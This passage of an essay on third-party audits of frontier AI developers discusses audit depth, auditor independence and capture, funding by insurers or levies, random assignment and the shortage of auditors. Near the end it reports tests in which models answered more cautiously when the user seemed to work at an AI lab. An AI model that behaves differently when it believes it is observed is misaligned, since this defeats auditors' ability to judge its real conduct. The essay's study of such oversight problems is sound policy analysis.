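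Level 1 is a short assessment of particular AI systems, roughly the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors look at the company as well as its models and see much more private information. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 requires deeper and longer access. At level 4, which nobody yet knows how to do in full, auditors would check continuously and be able to detect deception even by a determined company. Governments that didn't trust each other could then rely on the result in a treaty.

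Most social audits would rank low on such a scale because the auditor depends on payrolls that the manager supplies. A label showing this might have discouraged brands from treating the audits as proof of compliance. But labels help only if customers or regulators ask for a high level, because a developer that pays for its own audit has a reason to buy the cheapest level they will accept.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep monitoring developers between full audits. A yearly report on a model can go out of date as soon as the developer changes a filter or releases a successor. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law instead provides for conformity assessments, audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before release and again after significant changes.

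In a 12 September 2026 essay urging developers to slow down, Dario Amodei proposed something close to continuous auditing, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. The company could redact sensitive material, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

Krywko's interviewees doubted that these evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks, until they are almost friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

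Evaluators who spend months inside an AI developer may become more lenient as they get to know its staff, but they should also see far more than a visitor would. Returning factory auditors reported only slightly fewer violations than new ones, so the extra access could be worth some leniency. However, daily friendships probably affect judgment more than a second visit to a factory does. Replacing the evaluators regularly, and giving them an employer that doesn't depend on the developer for work, would reduce this risk.

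### Other ways to pay

An insurer that has to pay when a model causes harm has a reason to choose a strict auditor, because it loses money if the auditor is too lenient. Insurers have begun to enter the market. Desai reports that AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, and the American accountants' body AICPA recently combined a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

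An insurer cares about the losses it covers, though. If a policy pays at most US$50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to treat a US$5 billion disaster differently from a US$50 million one, and Illinois is concerned with the larger kind. Scam victims' losses would matter to the insurer only if the victims could make the developer pay.

A levy would be better suited to rare disasters. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the law. The state could extend this charge to cover audits and hire the auditors itself. A developer would then pay the same whether its auditor was strict or lenient. Developers that fund a regulator should not also sit on its board, as factory owners do in Bangladesh.

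Letting a government choose the auditor creates a different risk. Emil Michael is a vice-chair of the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines. As a Pentagon official, he wrote the memorandum that defended labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the task force picked Anthropic's auditor, the company would have some reason to doubt the choice was neutral.

Random assignment would help with this, because neither the developer nor an official could choose the auditor. California's register could supply the names. We can't tell from the Gujarat experiment how well random assignment would work without central payment and back-checks. It also requires enough auditors. If only five firms can audit a frontier developer and three of them have recently worked for it, the developer can easily guess which firm will be assigned.

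### Too few auditors and unfinished standards

Finding even five might be hard at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives them about a year and a half to prepare. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make a full audit large and expensive.

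Desai worries that high costs would keep smaller developers out of the system. Illinois avoids this by exempting companies with less than US$500 million in revenue, and larger companies can afford an audit. For them, the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. The shortage also gives auditors some bargaining power, since a developer that dismisses a strict firm may struggle to replace it. Garment factories in the main exporting countries had many more audit firms to choose from.

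Critics also ask what auditors would measure developers against. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards for the safety of frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for third-party audits without stating what has to exist before anyone can carry them out.

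An auditor who identifies themselves to a model may see unusually careful behaviour. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported on tests of frontier models that kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both random samples and deliberate tests.

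These are good reasons to distrust a certificate of a model's safety, but weaker reasons to delay audits altogether, because some checks don't depend on a mature science of AI risk. An auditor can already find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported the results truthfully and closed the accounts it said it had closed. A second auditor with access to the same records can repeat that work to check the first auditor's findings.
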